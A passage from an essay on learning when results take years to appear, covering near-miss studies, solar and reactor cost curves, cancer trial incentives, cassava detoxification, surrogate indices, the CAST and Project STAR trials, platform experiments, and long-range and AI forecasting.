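
But these extra cases are ambiguous. When two aircraft nearly collide, one person can conclude that flying is more dangerous than it looks and another that the safeguards work. Detailed study of one event has a similar weakness, because colleagues can easily agree on a story that is wrong. March and colleagues distinguished a reliable account, which people share and keep to, from a valid one, which helps them to predict and control what happens next.

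Learning from near-misses also works better for sudden harms than for slow ones. A pilot knows about a near-collision immediately, but no single moment shows that a reading method has almost failed a child. The district would have to detect the problem from test scores or attendance, whose connection with adult life is uncertain.

### Solar panels and reactors

Industry offers a rough test of whether faster cycles lead to faster improvement. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies that come in small, cheap units with ones that come in large, expensive units. The small ones tended to spread faster, and their costs tended to fall faster as producers gained experience.

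Solar panels and nuclear reactors are the usual examples. Since the 1970s, solar modules have become roughly a fifth cheaper each time the total ever produced has doubled. Reactors in the United States became more expensive as utilities built more of them. Arnulf Grubler, who also worked on the 2020 paper, had found in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that costs rose in France too, even though a single utility there built reactors in standardised series.

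Small units have an advantage because there are more of them. If each doubling in the number of units cuts the unit cost by a fifth, going from one unit to a thousand takes about ten doublings and reduces the unit cost to 11 per cent of what it was. Going from one to a billion takes about thirty doublings and reduces it to 0.1 per cent.

These doublings aren't separate rounds of feedback, because ten thousand panels from the same production line are parallel trials. Still, the manufacturer can adjust the line the next month, whereas a reactor often takes most of a decade to build. A builder who waits for one reactor to be finished before designing the next completes two or three rounds in twenty years.

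The comparison between solar panels and nuclear reactors fits the scarce-rounds argument, but other factors could produce the same result, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the number of rounds. Factories make panels under controlled conditions, while crews assemble much of a reactor on site. American safety rules changed while reactors were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and reactors also grew larger and more complicated. Solar manufacturers benefited from subsidies and from techniques that the semiconductor industry had already developed. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering and colleagues, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, so reactors don't have to become more expensive.

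The comparison is also mostly about costs, which a manufacturer knows almost immediately. A solar panel should last 25 years or more, and nobody can observe that in a new design within a month. For durability, the panel maker is in nearly the same position as the reactor builder.

### Trials that nobody starts

Running trials in parallel can partly make up for having few rounds of feedback, if somebody pays for them. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) gives evidence from cancer drugs that companies are less willing to pay for trials when results take longer.

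A company usually applies for a patent before it tests a drug on patients, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application. Three years of trials leave up to 17 years of protected sales, and twelve years of trials leave up to eight, ignoring extensions and the time regulators need. Trials take longest for patients who would live a long time without the drug, because researchers have to wait to see whether it extends their lives. Budish and colleagues compare a trial in advanced prostate cancer that followed patients for about a year with one in early prostate cancer that followed them for about nine years.

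One study found many more clinical trials for cancers that kill quickly. Its data included just over 17,000 trials for recurrent cancers and only about 500 for preventing cancer. There could be reasons for this other than the wait for results. Dying patients have a more urgent need, and may accept side effects that healthier people would not.

Two further comparisons make the delay a more convincing explanation. In blood cancers, regulators have accepted earlier measurements in place of survival, so trials don't have to run longer when patients are expected to live longer, and the shortage of research on patients with better prospects disappeared. Publicly funded trials, whose sponsors have less reason to worry about patents, were also less skewed towards short trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the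 missing research. That figure depends on how productive the missing trials would have been, which nobody can observe, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Late results can therefore slow learning in two ways. Each trial takes longer, and investors start fewer trials. The shortage of trials is easier to fix, because a government can fund more of them or offer longer protection from competition, while the length of a trial depends on how quickly the cancer progresses.

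### How communities learned to eat cassava

People have sometimes solved problems whose effects take years to appear without trials, records or any understanding of the cause. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, gives the example of bitter cassava, a root crop that releases cyanide. Eating it raw can cause illness the same day. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms, but enough poison can remain to cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs in people who eat it for years.

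The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon avoid this with a procedure that takes several days. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and boil the liquid to drink. They leave the solids for two more days, then bake them. A cook who used trial and error to find out which steps matter would probably go wrong. If she only boiled the roots, she would save hours of work every day, the food would taste fine and her family would seem healthy for years. Like the factory manager, she would have good reason to think she had found an improvement.

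Henrich's explanation is that people copy the whole procedure from respected elders, including the parts that seem pointless, rather than testing the steps for themselves. Over many generations, households and communities with safer methods stay healthier, and others are more likely to imitate them or die out. Safer methods can therefore spread even if nobody lives long enough to connect them with better health.

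Detoxifying cassava was unusually well suited to this kind of learning. Many communities prepared it in different ways at the same time, and the root's chemistry stayed much the same for thousands of years, long enough for a method's effects to show. People could also tell from the bitterness and immediate sickness that the plant was dangerous, even if they couldn't tell when it had become safe. They may have first adopted some of the steps because the food kept longer or tasted better, in which case removing the poison was partly luck.

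Either way, the lesson came from harm to the health of people who used worse methods. Faithful copying preserves bad advice as well as good. European physicians, who also respected their elders, bled their patients for some two thousand years.

Cassava's later history shows that the process can be unreliable even for the same plant. The Portuguese brought cassava to Africa about four centuries ago, but not the Amazonian way of preparing it, and the crop grew well and spread quickly. Some African communities have since developed effective methods, but Henrich reports that these are spreading slowly and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in parts of the continent.

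## Can an early indicator stand in for the final outcome?

An early indicator, such as a test after one year, would let the district revise its reading programme every year instead of waiting thirteen or twenty years for each result. This helps only if most programmes that raise the test score also improve adult outcomes.

The district needs to know what happens to adult outcomes when a programme raises children's scores at seven. A strong correlation between scores and outcomes doesn't show this. Children of educated parents tend to score well at seven and to do well as adults, so the two would be correlated even if a higher score had no effect on adult outcomes.

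### How the surrogate index works

Medical researchers have long used early measurements as surrogates for final outcomes, such as tumour size in place of survival. A single surrogate seldom captures all of a treatment's effects. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed combining several surrogates into one prediction of the final outcome.

The method needs two sets of records. The older set contains early measurements and final outcomes for people who need not have taken part in any experiment. The other set, from the new experiment, contains early measurements and shows who received the programme, but has no final outcomes yet. Let Y be the final outcome, S the early measurements and X background facts such as parents' education.

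1. In the old records, estimate the average final outcome for people with each combination of early measurements and background: μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. For each child in the new experiment, put the child's own S and X into μ. The result is that child's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index in the comparison group from the average index in the programme group. The difference is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

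If μ is a weighted sum, the estimated effect is found by multiplying the programme's effect on each indicator by that indicator's weight in the old records, then adding the results. Suppose each extra point in reading goes with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in maths with 0.2. A programme that raises reading by 5 points and maths by 2 then has an estimated effect of 1.9 percentage points.

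The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, W indicates whether a child received the programme, P indicates which set of records the child belongs to, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Y(1) and Y(0) are the child's outcomes with and without the programme, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding values of S.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among similar children, who gets the programme has nothing to do with how they would have fared | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X, in the experiment |
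| Surrogacy | The programme affects the final outcome only through the early measurements | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment |
| Comparability | The old relation between early measurements and final outcome still holds | P ⊥ Y, given S and X |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Surrogacy is much harder to defend, because a programme may affect adults through a route that nobody measured. Even without such a route, surrogacy can fail if something unmeasured influences both the indicator and the final outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes lead to overestimates. Short-term engagement with a website might even rise while long-term retention falls, an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

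The old records may not be comparable with the experiment simply because schools have changed. If teachers used to move good readers into advanced classes, some of the later benefit associated with a high early score in those records came from the classes. The index will then exaggerate the effect of a new programme. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes this problem for later investments in general. The old records must also include children with scores like those in the experiment. If a programme produces scores that no child used to reach, the district has no earlier children to compare with those who reach them now.

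Athey and colleagues proved that researchers can't tell from the two sets of records whether all three assumptions hold, so they have to wait for the final outcomes to find out.

### A hidden path that reverses the answer

Suppose a new programme drills children in reading. Their scores go up, but they come to dislike books, and the district measures only the scores.

| | Effect of the programme | Effect of one point on the chance of finishing school | Contribution |
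|---|---|---|---|
| Reading score | +8 points | +0.5 percentage points | +4 |
| Enjoyment of reading | −10 points | +0.6 percentage points | −6 |
| Total | | | −2 |

If scores and enjoyment were unrelated in the old records, the district would predict a gain of 4 percentage points from a programme that causes a loss of 2. More realistically, children in those records who read better also enjoyed reading more. If each extra point of score went with half a point more enjoyment, the weight on the score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the predicted gain would be 6.4 percentage points. The test would look like a stronger predictor even though the estimate would be further from the actual loss of 2 points.

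An index that included enjoyment would give the right answer, −2. This is the main reason for using several indicators. Athey and colleagues describe a clickbait advertisement that gets many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Also measuring the time those people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. But the district has to think of measuring enjoyment before it knows that it matters.

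### Tests against known results

Researchers can test the method by trying to predict the known long-run result of an old experiment without using that result. Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The Riverside experiment had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

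| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the advantage later shrank. An estimate that assumed the effect in the first six quarters would continue would have been nearly twice the true effect. The index allowed for the fading and came close to the true effect after a year and a half instead of nine years.

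The result is impressive, but only the nine-year data show that six quarters were enough. Someone who used only the first quarter would have estimated barely a sixth of the effect. The indicator also overlaps with the outcome it predicts, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. Comparability failed the researchers' direct test, though the discrepancy in employment was only about one percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

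Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials in developing countries. The trials covered programmes such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, and followed people for between 5 and 20 years. Across 743 combinations of treatment, outcome and early data, all ten versions of the index underestimated the effect on average. The shortfall was between 0.049 and 0.069 standard deviations, or about half to two-thirds of the average true effect of 0.105. Even the most accurate versions had a typical error of about 0.10, roughly as large as the average effect.

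Bernard and colleagues think the main cause was missing indicators. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but relying on that is risky for any single programme. In the version they studied most closely, the errors averaged −0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.089. If the errors follow a bell curve, the index is higher than the true effect about 29 per cent of the time.

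Their test was also easier than a real district's task. They built each index from the comparison group of the same trial, so the old and new children came from the same place and time. A district would have to use records of earlier children, possibly from somewhere else. The bias wasn't smaller when the index predicted better in the old data, so a good fit gives a district little assurance that the bias will be small. The evidence on whether a longer wait makes the bias worse was inconclusive.

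Estimates based on the index had standard errors about half as large as those based on the actual long-run outcomes, because the index leaves out much of the luck in people's later lives. That precision can create false confidence, since a narrow margin of error around a biased estimate may exclude the true value.

The method has done better over shorter periods. Netflix runs A/B tests, in which it randomly gives members different versions of its service. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared an index from the first 14 days with the result after 63 days in 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 versions in all. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. However, always predicting no significant effect would have matched the 63-day conclusion about 79 per cent of the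 time, because that share of the results weren't statistically significant.

Seventy-nine per cent of the versions that Netflix would have launched using the index also passed at 63 days. The index picked out 65 per cent of all the versions that passed, and none that turned out significantly harmful. Netflix would need about 53 per cent more tests to find as many good versions, but it could run up to four times as many tests if each took two weeks. A company may therefore reasonably accept a worse indicator if it can run more tests. But predicting seven more weeks of someone's behaviour is much easier than predicting how a childhood will turn out.

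*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by raw revenue in the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's existing practice. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning how early revenue relates to later revenue, which required at least one completed 18-month period.

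### The heart drugs in CAST

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra heartbeats. These sometimes turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. It seemed reasonable that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts. A portable heart monitor can show quickly whether a drug reduces extra beats, while a study of deaths needs hundreds of patients and months or years.

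The American regulator approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a serious rhythm disorder. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data had already linked it to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease. In 1987, researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack saved lives.

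The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. In the main comparison, 755 of them took flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 took a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the researchers stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die from a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9).

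The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as intended, but they also affected survival in another way, which *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes to scar tissue and poor blood supply in the damaged hearts. The surrogacy condition behind the surrogate index therefore failed, and a count of extra beats would have made the drugs look beneficial. The researchers then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which they stopped in 1992 because more patients on the drug were dying.

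The philosopher Bennett Holman regards the episode as a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the manufacturers' financial interests influenced the evidence. If he is right, part of the problem was who promoted the theory. Early indicators appeal to sellers because they allow sales to begin before anyone has measured a product's effect on deaths.

Doctors may also have generalized too far from CAST. Treatment guidelines extended its warning to patients with quite different heart diseases, whom the trial hadn't included. This is also a failure of comparability, since a result from one group of patients may not hold for another.

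CAST found the harm within about two years because the drugs killed quickly. If they had taken twenty years to kill, doctors could have prescribed them for most of a career while seeing good results on the monitor.

### The classrooms in Project STAR

An early indicator can also hide a benefit. In Project STAR, which began in Tennessee in 1985, researchers randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes of about 15 or about 22 pupils from kindergarten to third grade. Children in better classrooms, as judged by their classmates' end-of-year scores, did better on tests at first, but that advantage faded in later grades.

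*How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty and colleagues, 2011) linked the pupils to administrative records from adulthood. Those from better classrooms earned more at 27 and were more likely to have gone to college. Being in a small class also raised college attendance at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on earnings at 27, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

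Someone who judged the classrooms by test scores at fourteen would have concluded that the benefits had disappeared. Scores at the end of kindergarten would have been a better guide. In the Californian job programme, later data mostly improved the prediction, but in Tennessee a later test gave a worse one. A district can't assume that an indicator measured closer to the final outcome is more reliable.

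The benefits may have lasted through something other than test scores. Chetty and colleagues found that gains persisted in non-cognitive measures, such as effort and behaviour in class. An index that included these measures might have picked up gains that the later tests missed. But the evidence that these measures mattered came about 25 years after the children started school.

### From clicks to retention

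Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products people see online, provide much more experience with early indicators than schools could. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting two weeks or less. Companies can measure clicks immediately, but they care more about retention, meaning whether people still use the service months later.

For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities to compare what they had learned. Most agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign. The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including content quality. Microsoft had looked for experiments in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none.

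| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, it was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a group of users | After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the control group |

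A company that relied on the early results would have sent more notifications, kept the clickbait and promoted the trashy videos. Even if the results of only a few experiments reverse like this, those experiments matter a lot, because in them users come to regret what attracted them.

It is also hard to know how rare reversals are because, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually end experiments early when the effects are very large, and they especially avoid continuing ones that look bad. The experiments that last long enough to check an indicator are therefore unrepresentative.

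The experts generally preferred simple indicators. A short-run version of the outcome itself, such as daily visits in the first week as a guide to daily visits later, is often hard to improve on. More elaborate indices are harder to explain, and managers lose trust in a number when nobody can tell them why it moved. Most of the experts also thought an index works only within one class of experiments, so an index built from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team that changes the ranking of posts. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Netflix evaluated a new indicator on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests the indicator would be used for. Netflix adopted it and had computed it for 257 more tests by the time of the paper.

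Retention is a final outcome only for the company. Someone may open an app every day for years while wishing she could stop, and her visits would still count as a success. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about training AI systems on users' immediate preferences.

### What it costs to check an indicator

Checking an early indicator requires the long-run experiments it is supposed to replace. To work out the weights in an index from experiments alone, researchers need at least as many long-run experiments as the index has indicators. A district with five indicators would need at least five trials of thirteen years. The trials can run in parallel, so one thirteen-year wait could be enough if they all started in time, but few people start them in time. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller,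 2023) cites a review of early childhood programmes that found only one randomised evaluation reporting long-term effects on employment.

The programme will have changed by the time the final results arrive. A district that revises its reading programme every year in response to test scores will have done so about a dozen times before the first children leave school. Their results will show whether the test was a good guide to the original programme, but will be much weaker evidence about the current one, which the district has spent twelve years adjusting to raise the score.

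Choosing by an imperfect indicator leads to disappointment even when nobody games the indicator. Suppose the true effects of possible programmes average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the index has unrelated errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the best-looking of 100 programmes will have an estimated effect of about 0.35 and a true effect of about 0.18, so the district still gains, but half as much as it expected.

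The greater danger comes from searching for ways to raise the indicator itself. One of the experts gave the example of a platform team that notices that users who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people open the app on day seven, but this no longer predicts later activity, because they are responding to the notification rather than acting out of habit. Drilling for a reading test could likewise raise scores without helping the children. The more designs the district can try, the more likely it is to find one that has this effect, and records from ordinary classrooms would not show the problem.

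A new kind of programme, such as lessons from a chatbot, raises the same difficulty even if nobody games the indicator. The district has no records of earlier children who learned that way, so it can't build an index and would have to rely on something else, such as an expert or machine forecast.

Sigerson and colleagues concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, though even a few can reveal a lot about whether an indicator works. A school district could similarly keep a randomly chosen group of schools on the old programme and follow the pupils into adulthood, while using the test for yearly decisions in its other schools. Pupils kept on the old programme would miss out on a better one if the new programme works, but would be protected if it doesn't.

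## Can forecasts or simulations replace waiting?

An early indicator lets a district predict adult outcomes from something it has already measured. A forecaster could predict those outcomes before the programme enrols any children. If such forecasts were accurate enough, the district could treat them as results and revise its plans every week.

For that, a forecast has to tell good programmes from bad ones. Suppose 80 per cent of children finish school. A forecaster who predicts 80 per cent for every programme will be right on average but won't help anyone choose. Forecasters call this first quality calibration, meaning that events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. The quality this forecaster lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out positive. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, reflects both:

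Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

People have published forecasts for decades. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to check how past forecasts of ten years or more had turned out, but found it hard to learn much from them.

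Many of the long-range forecasts were too vague to score. One forecast, made in 1964, was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Two sources could have settled it, but one counted only people aged 15 and over, and their figures conflicted anyway.

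Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50 per cent confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90 per cent confident. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison, such as an extension of the existing trend, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises had gone back to check the forecasts.

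Almost none of the studies had assigned methods at random, so they could rarely show why one method did better than another. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far the findings applied to a grantmaker, whose staff write their forecasts quickly and often lack a clear record of how frequently similar events have happened.

These are mostly faults of record-keeping, so they don't show that long-range forecasting is impossible. A well-designed experiment would avoid them, but it would take at least ten years to produce its first result.

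### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had started a small experiment of this kind in 1988. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored it in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people who had worked on the subject professionally as experts, and the others were well-educated generalists.

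The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows what someone would have scored by using the true frequency of change as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
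| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The experts clearly had some skill at forecasting changes in nuclear weapons. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for non-experts. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

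In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) measured discrimination separately, as the chance that a forecast for a case where the event happened was higher than one for a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for nuclear experts, but from 0.86 to 0.75 on borders. Tetlock and colleagues took up political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that long-range forecasts work where causes are regular. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders move for many local reasons. Experts have an advantage when the pattern is regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone.

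The result is surprisingly good for people who spent about a minute on each country. But the nuclear successes were all about just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. And the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts on nuclear war if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, because they thought it less likely. Their Brier score on that question would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the non-experts.

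The forecasters predicted what would happen, but a school district also needs to know how much a particular policy would change the outcome, and nobody asked them that. Someone can be very good at predicting which children will finish school without knowing whether a new reading programme would help them.

### The tournament on existential risk

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a larger and more recent set of forecasts. Its 169 participants answered questions about threats to humanity over the coming decades and up to 2100. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

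Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Some of the errors were large for three-year forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. A district that had used those forecasts as feedback would have misjudged both technologies.

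Average scores can hide how much harder distant questions are. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record their predictions, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for predictions that came due within a year and 0.140 for those that took more than five. People probably picked easier questions for the distant future. The longer group also had only 1,369 predictions, compared with more than 36,000 in the shorter one.

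### Who can check a long-range forecaster?

A forecaster who specialises in 20-year outcomes learns from results no faster than a teacher does, so she has only one chance to correct her method in a 40-year career.

A forecaster can make hundreds of forecasts at once, but they tend to go wrong together. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, upset forecasts made in 2015 about schools, travel, health and employment. If the errors in any two of her forecasts have a correlation of 0.05, 200 forecasts provide about as much information about her accuracy as 18 independent ones.

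One alternative to waiting is to find people who do well on short-range questions and trust them on long-range ones. In Tetlock's data, the nuclear experts were slightly ahead at 5 years and further ahead at 25, which is mildly encouraging. The tournament is less encouraging, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks by 2100. Short-range skill may still be useful over long periods, since nobody yet knows whose views about 2100 are right. But picking the best short-range forecasters wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they disagree among themselves about as much as everyone else. The next group of questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the tournament.

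### Scoring forecasters without the answer

Some researchers have tried to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can settle for decades. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing good forecasters into two teams that don't communicate and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about their median.

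The method's weakness is that forecasters can all win without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. Serious modelling might give an answer of 500 million and a quick web search 100 million, but if all three write zero, they agree perfectly and all collect the prize. The method therefore assumes that at least one forecaster will always do the work, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

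It also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language can expect to score better by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 per cent. But people who read the same journals aren't independent, and might well all miss it.

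In a randomised experiment, forecasters scored with reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no such incentive. This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort. But the experiment needed questions with known answers, so it couldn't test forecasts of outcomes decades away.

Karger and colleagues then asked superforecasters how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Governments tend to order people to wear masks when an epidemic is already bad, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives could still correctly predict more deaths in a world with a mask order than in one without. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. A district asking about a new programme would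 need to do this too, since schools in trouble may be the first to try it.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, there is a fixed chance that the process stops. The last forecaster has seen the most, so her probability, r, stands in for the truth. Someone who changed the forecast from p to q receives

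payment = r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose someone raises the forecast from 50 to 70 per cent. That person earns 0.17 if the last forecaster says 80 per cent and loses 0.17 if she says 40 per cent. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, so that nobody gains by misleading whoever comes next.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. They assume that all the forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent of one another's, given the truth. The last assumption seems the most doubtful for slow outcomes. If all the forecasters relied on the same mistaken study of reading, the last one will repeat the mistake and the rest will be paid for agreeing with her.

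An ordinary market that pays out at its own final price looks worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares it to a bubble, because the price isn't tied to anything outside the market. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices were right about 75 per cent of the time, but the traders had thought real results would decide their payments, so this doesn't show that such markets work.

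All of these methods usefully reward effort and honesty, but none detects an error that the whole group shares. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring would be valuable even if it improved knowledge only one to five years ahead.

### Early signposts

Another approach is to look for a short-term question whose answer should change people's minds about a long-term one. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together, the two groups looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would shift their forecasts the most.

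A signpost can be informative without bringing forecasters closer to agreement. Suppose one forecaster gives a reading programme a 70 per cent chance of benefiting its pupils in adult life, and another gives it 20 per cent. They agree that the pupils have an 80 per cent chance of borrowing more library books by the age of ten if the programme will benefit them, and a 40 per cent chance if it won't. If the pupils do borrow more books, the forecasts rise to 82 and 33 per cent, which leaves them 49 points apart instead of 50.

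The 80 and 40 per cent are also guesses. As with the surrogate index, checking them requires knowing how children in earlier programmes turned out. No such records exist for a signpost about something unprecedented. People who set one still have to say in advance what would change their minds, which makes bad news harder to explain away.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

All this concerns human forecasters, and AI may be much better. If an AI could predict in an afternoon how a reading programme would affect pupils as adults, the district could revise the programme and get new feedback as often as it liked.

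AI forecasters have improved. In a public tournament between July and October 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median human forecaster, and did no better than answering 50 per cent to every question. By October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If progress continued in a straight line, the models would match superforecasters in late 2026. Special training also made a fairly small model competitive with much larger commercial ones on questions about events between May and August 2025.

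Those tests cover days or months, and nobody has been able to find out whether models can forecast twenty years ahead. Matching superforecasters on next month's news doesn't show that a model can, because the superforecasters' own long-range accuracy is mostly unknown.

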